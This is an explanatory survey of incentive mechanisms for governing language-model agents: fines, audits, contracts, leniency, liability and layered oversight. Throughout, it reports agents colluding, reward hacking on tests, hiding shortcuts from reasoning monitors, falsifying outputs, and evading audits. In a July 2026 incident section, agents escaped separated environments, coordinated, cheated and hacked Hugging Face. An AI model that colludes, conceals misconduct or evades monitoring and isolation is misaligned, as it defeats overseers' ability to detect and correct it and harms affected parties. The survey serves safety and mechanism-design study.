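Some systems are designed to move from changing payoffs to changing interactions. *Institutional AI* (2026) simulates markets where language models run competing firms and a regulator penalizes signs of collusion. One firm running on GPT-5 Mini faced a penalty of 100% of its profits and had already paid $3,028.20. Under its instructions, persistent coordination could lead to suspension, but two clean rounds would bring relief. A firm that loses all its profits has no financial reason to keep trading except the prospect of recovery. The regulator can't take more than 100%, so suspension is its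 main remaining threat.

### Separating incentives from sorting

If harm falls after a marketplace introduces a fine, sellers may be working more carefully, or careless sellers may have left. Economists face the same problem when a company changes how it pays its workers. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite switched its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per installation, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour.

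Lazear found that output per worker was 36% higher under the new system, after allowing for the month and year. Comparing each installer only with their own earlier output gave a gain of 20%, so just over half of the increase came from the same people producing more. Most of the rest came from changes in the workforce, since productive installers became less likely to leave than others. Some of the rest could also reflect the order in which the company introduced the system.

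These percentages are approximations based on logarithms. Exact conversion gives increases of 43% and 22%, and the version of the study published in 2000 reports a total of 44%.

Paid sick leave fell by almost 60% under the same pay system, but individual installers took about as much as before. Nearly all of the fall came from turnover, as people who often took sick leave left and the company hired people who rarely did. The change in output, by contrast, came largely from installers changing their behavior.

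Evidence from human workers suggests that the incentive effect is real. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* reports an experiment in which workers at a tree-planting company planted 20% more when they were paid by output than when they were paid a fixed wage.

*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial in Rwanda that measured both effects. The researchers randomly assigned local labor markets to offer new primary-school teachers either performance pay or a fixed wage. Once the teachers had jobs, the researchers unexpectedly reassigned schools at random between the two contracts. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort, and by 0.20 including its effect on who applied. Selection accounted for about a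 fifth of the gain, a smaller share than at Safelite.

A code marketplace could make Lazear's comparison with its own records. Suppose 26% of jobs are harmful before a fine and 15% afterward, and the sellers that stayed had a rate of 20% before the fine. Then 6 percentage points of the improvement came from other sellers leaving and 5 from the remaining sellers changing their work. The marketplace would also need a comparison group without the fine, since the remaining sellers might have improved anyway.

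### Deterrence and incapacitation

Criminologists make a similar distinction between deterrence and incapacitation. According to the National Academies' *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration*, deterrence prevents crime through the threat of punishment, while incapacitation prevents it by physically isolating offenders. The standard model of incapacitation has no behavioral component and estimates the crimes prevented by multiplying the rate at which offenders commit crimes by the time they spend in prison. Similarly, a filter's effect depends on how many harmful jobs it blocks.

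Prison both deters crime and keeps offenders from committing it while they are locked up, so a fall in crime after sentences increase doesn't show which effect caused it. *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Kessler and Levitt, 1998) separates the two effects by studying a 1982 California law that added time to prison sentences offenders would have served anyway. At first, the law kept nobody in prison who would otherwise have been free, so any immediate fall in crime had to come from deterrence.

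In Kessler and Levitt's 1998 draft, crimes covered by the law fell by more than 10% in the first year compared with other crimes. The published estimate was only 4%, according to the National Academies, and that figure is also disputed. Kessler and Levitt used data from alternate years. When Webster and colleagues used every year, they found that these crimes had started to fall before the law passed. Levitt replied that the crimes covered by the law had fallen more than others in California, and that the rest of the country did not show the same pattern.

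A marketplace could use the same method by extending suspensions from four weeks to eight. During the first four weeks after the change, the new rule keeps out no more sellers than the old one would have, so if careless work falls compared with a similar market, the threat of longer suspensions is probably responsible. This works only if sellers know about the new rule.

Research on incapacitation also shows why removing more agents can bring less and less benefit. In a survey of prisoners in California, the median robber reported about five robberies a year, but a tenth of robbers reported 107 or more. Frequent offenders are more likely to be caught, so those still free tend to commit far fewer crimes. Likewise, once a marketplace has removed its worst sellers, each further removal will prevent less harm. A stricter threshold may also begin to catch honest sellers, as SWARM's did at 0.20.

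Incapacitation also prevents less harm when someone else replaces the offender who was removed. The National Academies describe a Milwaukee street corner where police made 94 drug arrests in three months, yet the drug market continued to thrive because new dealers took over. An operator can replace a suspended software agent much faster by opening another account.

Agents can also resubmit rejected jobs. In the 100-job example, suppose sellers can submit each job up to three times and the filter's errors are independent. The filter then blocks 42% of bad jobs, down from 75%, because it has to reject a job all three times to keep it out. The number of harmful jobs rises from 11.7 to 18.4, slightly more than under the charge that reformed half the bad jobs.

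## How language-model agents respond to payments, penalties and enforced rules

The formulas for audits, fines and reward sharing assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Language models sometimes do this, but whether they do depends heavily on how the prompt presents the choice.

Cobben and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a public list of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, the security chiefs of two payment processors learn that someone has altered their shared ledger, and each must decide whether to report it. If both report, both companies pay fines but can repair the records. If only one reports, that company takes the blame and its rival gains its customers.

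Each model played both sides of every scenario. Across 15 models, 61% of the outcomes gave the two sides the highest possible total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the average was 47%, and results for individual models ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

The researchers then removed the stories and showed 14 of the models only a table of payoffs, with the options labeled Action A and Action B. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to about zero in 12 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost always cooperating with a copy of itself to always defecting. The same model can therefore fit the formulas almost perfectly or hardly at all. Results from bare payoff tables may be a poor guide to how an agent that writes payment scripts will behave, and vice versa.

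### Mechanisms that a prompt only describes

Cobben and colleagues tested five mechanisms on six models by adding a few sentences to each scenario. In the table, cooperating means doing one's part to reach the outcome that the researchers rated best for the two sides combined.

| Mechanism | What the added sentences told each model |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side intends to cooperate |
| Contract | A binding agreement commits the other side to cooperate |
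| Penalty | You will pay substantial penalties if you don't cooperate |
| Payment | The other side will pay you significant compensation if you cooperate |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you cooperate |

The share of outcomes with the highest total payoff rose by 3 percentage points with contracts and by 31 with a mediator. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 scenarios and eight models, the gains were 13 points with contracts and 18 with a mediator. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a post that summarizes the work, reports that penalties and payments raised the share by 14 to 18 percentage points in that version. The mediator raised the share most both times, but the large change in the figure for contracts suggests that the size of the gains depends on the scenarios and models used.

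Nobody enforced any of these mechanisms. The models played each game once, no money changed hands, and the prompts gave no amounts. The payment prompt stated that cooperating would be more profitable than any alternative, so the model didn't have to work that out. The mediator prompt told the model what to do, so some of its large effect may come from models following advice. These results show how models react to a description of an incentive, but not how large a fine or payment needs to be.

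Two of the mechanisms, contracts and messages, backfired in Chicken, where cooperating means swerving out of the other driver's way and the drivers crash if neither swerves. Crashes rose from 6% of outcomes to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. This happened because both prompts described only the other side's behavior, so each player learned that the other would swerve. A driver who believes this does best by going straight, so both went straight and crashed.

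The models in these crashes were responding sensibly to what they had been told. The contract also gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting against a committed cooperator earns the highest payoff. Binding both players to the contract, and telling them both that they are bound, would avoid these problems.

The scores also come from models playing copies of themselves. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, the rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 13 points lower on average, because cooperative models often met defectors. A marketplace where agents have many different owners would look more like these mixed pairings.

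### Contracts that change what both sides receive

Payments changed the agents' scores in *CoopEval*, which tested six models in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game of investment and trust, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. Every model was prompted to maximize its own points.

In *CoopEval*, five of the six models defected almost every time when there was no mechanism. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but free-rode in about 80% of its public goods games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an earlier study of a public goods game with optional sanctions, found that reasoning models became free-riders. *CoopEval* found the same selfishness in newer models that don't reason at length before answering, so reasoning can't be the only cause.

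Each agent proposed a contract that set payments between the players for particular actions, and the agents voted on the proposals. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose the winning contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

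Agents could also hand their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating only if both players delegate to it. This mediator makes the moves itself, whereas the one in the experiment by Cobben and colleagues only gave advice.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, *CoopEval* simulated 1,000 steps of selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

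| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, detailed records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts were the most effective mechanism in *CoopEval* but the least effective in the benchmark by Cobben and colleagues. This is probably because *CoopEval*'s contracts changed both players' payoffs, while those in the other benchmark were a statement about one player.

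In theory, every mechanism in the table except the simple version of reputation can support full cooperation between rational players who look ahead at every stage. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of them, so the models still had to find the better outcome. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own gain, which suggests that they cooperated because the mechanism made cooperation benefit them. GPT-4o was an exception because it sometimes recognized that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

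A contract can raise the total payoff without dividing it evenly. Gemini 3 Flash, answering without reasoning, averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and *CoopEval* describes it as sometimes too nice. Its score rose to 0.80 after selection reduced the share of models that occasionally defected.

Selection made cooperation more common under the mechanisms and less common without them. The result is useful for a platform whose users switch to whichever agent earns most, but it doesn't show what a model would learn if a developer trained it under these contracts.

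These games are also simple enough for a contract to specify every relevant action. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that can't cover everything relevant. Suppose one coding job needs slow, thorough testing and another needs a quick repair, but the contract can't distinguish between them. The incentives must then be the same for both, so self-interested agents may do the wrong thing in one of them.

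Huang and colleagues prove that if every mechanism the designer could use leaves some situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium, then some welfare is lost under any of them. This follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, and it is harder to determine how often real contracts are limited enough for it to apply.

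Huang and colleagues extended two of the games so that each player also chose a level of effort that nobody else could observe. Contracts made language models more cooperative, and models that also gave weight to the other players' payoffs did better still. The contracts the models negotiated fell well short of the best possible ones.

### Enforced fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* uses a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. A regulator imposes penalties on the firms while they are still playing, whereas *CoopEval*'s agents chose their own contracts.

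Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. They can't communicate, but both see past prices, quantities and profits. In the experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, each product sells for 100 minus half the total quantity. For example, one firm might pay 40 per unit to make the first product and 50 to make the second, while its rival pays 50 for the first and 40 for the second.

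| Per round | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 47 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of its dearer product | 27 | 0 |
| Price of each product | 63 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Each firm gains 356 per round if both make only their cheaper product, and customers pay more. *Institutional AI* compared three regimes:

- With no governance, the prompt told each firm to maximize its long-run profit.
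- With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that regulators might monitor the firms but stated no penalty.
- With enforced sanctions, a program watched the market, penalized firms and sent both of them a notice each round.

The program looked for four signs of collusion: firms changing their output in the same direction at once, firms keeping their outputs unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It opened a case if these measures crossed fixed thresholds.

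A firm first received a warning. If the signs of coordination continued, it lost 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to suspension. A firm that returned to a more balanced output for two rounds earned a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level.

*Institutional AI* uses the same deterrence condition as earlier sections but leaves out false positives. In the example above, a 35% fine costs a firm that earns 1,800 a total of 630, which cancels the gain from dividing the market if the fine is imposed in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine needs to be imposed in only 20%. A 5% fine would cost the firm only 90, too little to deter the firms even if it were imposed every time. This may help explain why fines of a few percent did little to stop collusion in the other simulated markets described earlier.

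The researchers ran each regime 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each firm's specialization and each product's concentration with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
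| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average grade for all six pairs. The prohibition reduced the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

The threat of sanctions was rarely enough on its own. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The first sanction usually came around the fifth round. Firms seem to have changed their behavior after being penalized, so a marketplace that copied this system should expect to use it often.

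The sanctions may not explain the whole effect, because the notices also advised firms under review or facing penalties to diversify across products, and reported how close they were to relief. Firms under the written prohibition received no such feedback. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

The grades also rest on the same measures that the program was policing. If two firms deliberately kept total output small and each made half of it, they would keep prices high and still score well on both specialization and concentration. Profits fell under the sanctions, but partly because of the fines, so the drop doesn't establish that customers paid less. The researchers acknowledge that firms could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

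### How compliance changes with the chance and size of a penalty

A designer would like to know how often a language model complies at an audit probability of 5%, 10% or 20%, and how that changes with the fine, but few experiments test several audit probabilities or several fines. Okamoto and colleagues changed the audit probability and the fine together, and Malenfant varied a share of a reward instead of a penalty.

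*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) comes closer by changing how often offenders face consequences. It simulates a society of AI agents that can commit crimes, report them and receive sanctions. In one experiment, victims and witnesses could file a report from anywhere. Two versions of the society differed in how they proved reports, and one used a proof system called CoordX. The table gives totals across five runs of each version.

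| | Ordinary proof | CoordX proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 | 36 |
| Sanctions per 100 crimes | 14 | 31 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

With CoordX, the chance that a crime led to a sanction more than doubled, and crimes fell by 23%. The deterrence condition predicts a decrease, but the evidence is weak. CoordX had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs, and a result at least that favorable would occur about 19% of the time if the proof system made no difference.

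In both versions, the sanctioned agent offended again after about 86% of sanctions. The sanctions may still have had some effect, since the agents that receive them are probably those most inclined to commit crimes. But the high rate suggests that a platform relying on these penalties would also need a way to suspend repeat offenders.

Even a vague notice can change how an agent works. *Truthgate* (2026) gave Anthropic's Sonnet model 60 coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly but could cheat on by writing code that recognized the tests. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that a person would review its work, that the session was being recorded, or that it should not write special cases to pass the tests.

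All three sentences reduced cheating, and none led the model to cheat on a task where it had previously been honest. They also did little or no harm to ordinary work. Of 30 tasks that the model could complete honestly, it passed 28 or 29 with each sentence and 29 without one.

A plain instruction therefore worked without any mention of checking. This makes the other two results harder to interpret, because a notice about review may work by reminding the model of a rule rather than by making it expect to be caught. If so, raising the audit probability might add little. *Truthgate* acknowledges that its data can't separate these explanations.

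Notices could also just move cheating to places that appear unmonitored to the model. *Truthgate* ruled out a shift large enough to return cheating to its original level, but its test had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size.

The instruction worked for the coding agent, but the written prohibition in *Institutional AI* barely reduced collusion. The coding agent had no stated reward for cheating, whereas the firms' prompts asked them to maximize profit, and the prohibition conflicted with that goal. The coding instruction also named one easily recognized act, while a firm can gradually specialize without ever deciding to collude.

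The equilibrium of an inspection game depends on each side responding to the other's payoffs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests whether language models do this, using a game called asymmetric matching pennies. Two players each choose left or right. The first wins x if both choose left and 1 if both choose right, while the second wins 1 if their choices differ. In equilibrium, the first player chooses left half the time, whatever x is. If x rises from 1 to 4, the second player chooses left 20% of the time instead of 50%.

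Several models instead responded to their own payoffs, as people do in the same game. The inspection game predicts that a larger penalty would only reduce audits. If sellers in a code marketplace behaved like these models, it would also make them more careful, at least at first. A designer should therefore treat the prediction as a description of the incentives and test how the actual models respond.

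*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses an inspection game, in which an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. In the human version, people play 150 rounds as the employee against a computer program. The paper studies how players reason about an opponent's thinking, so it doesn't supply the missing data on how compliance changes with audit probability.

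### Prompted models and trained models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that read about a mechanism or received its notices while playing, not from models trained under it. The firms in *Institutional AI* could adapt within a run by keeping notes on their plans and what they had learned, but the underlying models never changed. The language models tested in SWARM didn't change either. Ye and Steinhardt did fine-tune their agents, but not on reports or removals.

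There is less evidence from training. Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues show that payoffs can change a model during training, but neither shows how the size of fines or the frequency of audits during training affects the model.

Results for prompted models may not apply to training. A model that reads about a rare fine may work carefully from the start, but a short training run may never include the fine.

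*Institutional AI* proposes two ways to train models using its regulator. One would train them to imitate firms that complied. The other would reward a firm for its profit minus its penalties, so that each fine directly changed what the model learned. The second method could teach firms to compete, or to divide the market in ways that the regulator's four signs don't reveal. To tell which it had taught, researchers would need to measure prices and customers' losses separately from the signs that trigger the fines.

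## What incentive mechanisms can and cannot do for safety

A penalty applies only to misconduct that someone detects, so an agent can avoid it by behaving better or by hiding its misconduct. Training agents on penalties may produce either result.

### Penalties that teach concealment

Google got the second result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often shortcut-related words appeared, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

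The model also seems to have taken more shortcuts, although anyone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) according to which signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

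The best reply is that Google penalized the wrong thing. In a similar run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant. A developer can therefore penalize shortcuts in the finished work and use the reasoning only for monitoring. But this was one small run, and keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a penalty unrelated to honesty, for drifting too far from the original model, led a model to take shortcuts while its reasoning described honest work.

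The same problem can arise in a marketplace that only fines agents. Suppose a coding agent gains 2 from careless work, and disguising the carelessness reduces that gain by 0.5. The marketplace audits half of all jobs and fines the agent 10 when an audit reports carelessness. An audit catches open carelessness 80% of the time but disguised carelessness only 20% of the time, and it never reports careful work as careless.

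| | Payoff without a penalty | Payoff with the penalty | Reports per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, open | 2 | −2 | 40 |
| Careless, disguised | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

The penalty makes the agent switch from open to disguised carelessness. Reports fall by 75%, but every job is still careless. The marketplace has to set the penalty high enough to deter the violation that is hardest to detect, which here means above 15. It could also run a second, more thorough check on a few jobs without using the results for fines or training. Agents would then have no incentive to fool that check, so the marketplace could use it to measure whether work had improved.

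### Leniency for informers

Agents can also hide misconduct together. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) surveys how authorities fight collusion among people and companies, and how a platform could adapt the authorities' methods. Colluding agents could face fines, lose tools or communication channels, or be excluded from valuable deals. Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in the Cournot markets described earlier, but they work only if a regulator detects the collusion.

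Leniency programs get this evidence from the colluders. The first cartel member to confess escapes the punishment that the others receive. When the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Suppose two sellers are fixing prices and would each gain another 20 by continuing. The marketplace has a 10% chance of finding out without a report, in which case each loses 80. The first seller to report pays nothing, and the second pays 40. If both report, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives one seller's expected payoff.

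| | Other seller stays silent | Other seller reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 12 | −80 |
| Report, with immunity | 0 | −20 |
| Report, with immunity and a reward of 20 | 20 | −10 |

With immunity alone, mutual silence is still an equilibrium. But a seller does better by reporting if it believes the other has more than a one in six chance of reporting, so leniency works by making colluders distrust each other. Adding a reward of 20 for the first report makes reporting the dominant strategy.

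Rewards for informers create a new way to cheat. An owner could open two accounts, have them collude, and use one to report the other. If the reported account has a stake of only 10 and the owner abandons it, the pair makes a profit of 10. The marketplace can prevent this by never paying an informer more than it collects from the other colluding accounts.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee for programs that set prices. A regulator promises to top up the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, if the other sellers retaliate. In theory, sellers then race to cut prices and the regulator pays nothing, much as with the promises in Monderer and Tennenholtz's server example.

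Offering leniency for confessions has further problems with AI agents. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may have no internal representation of an agreement, and so nothing to confess. Other agents may punish an informer in later deals, and competitors may file false reports. An agent that can easily replace its identity has little to lose if a partner confesses, because it can return under a new one.

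### Making collusion harder

A platform can also change the conditions that help agents collude. In an open auction, colluding bidders can see when a member breaks their agreement and retaliate at once. Sealed bids let that member undercut the others before they find out. Idowu and colleagues also suggest delaying information about competitors' actions, bringing in new sellers, and mixing agents built on different models.

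Hiding agents' identities from one another would make lasting cartels harder to form, but it would also stop buyers from checking sellers' track records. The platform could instead keep those records itself and use them to assign jobs. Limiting communication has a similar drawback, because agents also need to communicate to do legitimate work together.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion in teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as assigning software work. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with a team that had only a public one. They measured how far each agent fell short of the best reward it could have earned, given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if its average shortfall was smaller than the rest of the team's. A language model also judged the messages for signs of collusion.

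| Models, out of 19 | No instruction to collude | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The private channel increased the pair's advantage | 11 | 15 |
| The judge's score rose by at least 1 on a 0–5 scale | 2 | 15 |

The result without instructions is weaker than it looks because any increase counted, however small. If the channel made no difference, chance alone would produce an increase in 11 or more models about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. The gap between the two rows in the first column still matters for auditors, because a pair can gain an advantage through messages that look harmless. Conversely, some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions.

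In a further test with pairs instructed to collude, a monitor read the private messages and exposed any coalition on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1. Exposure worked without a fine, but the monitor had full access to the private channel, which real colluders would try to prevent.

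Auditors can collude too, by taking bribes as well as by sharing rewards. In the earlier inspection game, any bribe between 4 and 10 would leave both the auditor and a careless seller better off, and a larger penalty would raise the maximum bribe the seller would pay. A random second audit helps most if the two auditors can't communicate and don't share weaknesses. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

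### Who is responsible for joint harm

Even when a marketplace detects harm, it may be unclear whom to penalize. Suppose two agents each write a flawed part of a payment script, and leaked card data causes losses of 60.

If the leak required both flaws, either agent could have prevented it by working carefully, so each is responsible for the full loss of 60 and the penalties add up to 120. If either flaw would have been enough, neither agent could have prevented the leak alone, so by the same reasoning neither is responsible. Splitting the loss equally makes the penalties add up to 60, but it can weaken incentives. When the leak requires both flaws, an agent that could prevent it at a cost of 40 would rather pay its share of 30.

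It can also be hard to work out what each agent contributed. Agents built on the same model may act alike because of their shared training, without having agreed to. And a harmful project can consist of parts that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for a spying campaign. As Anderson describes it, Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks and other Claude agents carried them out. An audit of any one of those agents might have found nothing wrong.

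*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to company law, which often holds a firm liable rather than its individual employees. A marketplace could likewise charge the full loss to whoever assembled the team. That person would then have a reason to choose careful agents and check how their work fits together. This is harder when agents with different owners meet on a platform and nobody is in charge of the group. The platform can still suspend the whole group without dividing the blame, but this includes any innocent members.

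### Rules before harm and liability after it

A fine can compensate victims, but it can't undo some kinds of harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that help determine when it is better to regulate an activity in advance than to make people pay for the harm they cause.

| Consideration | Liability works better when | Rules work better when |
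|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The people creating it know more | The authority knows more |
| Ability to pay | They can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what they own |
| Chance of escaping a claim | Victims can find and sue them | They are likely to escape |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so there are few claims | Checking compliance is cheap |

AI agents do badly on the middle two. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Suppose a careless payment script has a 1% chance of causing losses of 100,000, and careful work would remove this risk at a cost of 20. Careful work is worthwhile because the expected loss is 1,000. But the seller in the earlier example could lose at most 80, so its expected penalty is only 0.80. It would need at least 2,000 at stake to choose careful work, or 4,000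 if victims could trace only half of the losses to their source.

A rule that every payment script must pass a security test before use would work even on a seller with nothing to lose. The main argument for relying on incentives instead is that a seller knows which parts of its code it rushed, while a general test may miss an unusual flaw or require pointless work on a safe script. But a platform that has seen thousands of failures may know more about common flaws than any one seller.

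The choice between penalties and direct constraints also depends on the kind of harm. In a working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) argued that liability is suitable for ordinary accidents, while activities that pose serious health or environmental hazards need direct constraints. By that reasoning, a marketplace could rely on fines for badly formatted reports but should require approval before an agent changes software that runs a hospital.

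In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone is inadequate because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability alone is inadequate because some people escape claims or can't pay. The code marketplace could require a basic security test and hold a stake to cover flaws the test misses.

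### Agents that are not deterred

All of these penalties deter an agent only if the agent, or someone responsible for it, cares about the loss. An agent whose goal is unrelated to its payoffs will accept any fine that doesn't interfere with that goal. A platform can still exclude the agent if the platform notices the problem and the agent can't get around the exclusion.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in environments that were supposed to be separate. The agents set up a shared message board, used it to help each other cheat, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity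 came from an internal prototype model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

These agents responded to rewards, putting much of their effort into getting a passing score. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate instead of stopping. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group. Penalizing these agents individually would have had little effect.

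Audits would have faced problems too, because more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified outputs, although those they saw were easily noticed tests. Leniency might not have produced informers either. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group, though the *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

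Monitoring agents and keeping them apart look more promising. According to Anderson, OpenAI had intentionally turned off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring fails. Separating the agents could have prevented them from sharing methods and recruiting each other. But blocking one channel would not have been enough, because OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

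In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Tighter limits on outside access and a separate, traceable identity for each agent might have helped. In the GTG-1002 campaign, however, people directed the Claude agents, so fining the agents would have been pointless. Monitoring the whole project or identifying the people behind it could have helped.

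Exclusion can also leave behind mostly the groups that are hardest to find. Suppose a platform has 50 open and 50 covert groups of misbehaving agents, and each review removes 90% of the open groups and 10% of the covert ones. After one review, 50 groups remain, 45 of them covert. The first review removes half the groups, but the second removes only 18% of those left. The platform is still safer than before, as long as its operators don't take the drop in removals as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

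Anderson expects this kind of selection to leave more persistent and more ambitious groups over time. The OpenAI incident is mixed evidence for this because the group persisted but remained focused on getting answers to its tests.

### Several layers of protection

Because each mechanism has gaps, Tomašev and colleagues propose using many at once, arranged in four layers. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any task humans routinely can, may first emerge from a network of specialized agents rather than from one system. For this reason, they argue that safety measures should cover how agents interact.

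| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Stakes, charges for harm to others, circuit breakers, identities tied to legal owners |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, limits on what the agent can access |
| Monitoring and oversight | Tracking risks across the market, trained human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | Legal liability, safety standards, insurance, international agreements |

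A market could require agents to post a stake before they take on high-consequence tasks. Insurance could pay victims more than the agent owns, and insurers could charge risky agents more or refuse to cover them. Premiums have to reflect how each agent behaves, or insurance will weaken the agent's incentive to be careful. Circuit breakers would start with small steps, such as raising transaction costs for unusually active agents, and could go as far as pausing the whole market.

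Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for investigations secret because agents may otherwise stay just below them. To preserve deterrence, a platform could still publish its overall audit rate and penalties.

The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses 20% of dangerous actions, only 0.16% get past all of them. But if 5% of dangerous actions exploit a weakness that all four layers share, about 5.2% get past, or 32 times as many. A shared weakness is plausible if the agents, their monitors and the AI judges that settle disputes all run on similar models.

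### When protection costs too much

The argument against using so many measures begins with the fact that agents are useful because they can affect the world, so every connection that lets an agent do valuable work can also let it do harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the leakage problem, and *Virtual Agent Economies* concludes that a completely sealed market would be useless. Human approval of important actions would help, but people can't review millions of transactions.

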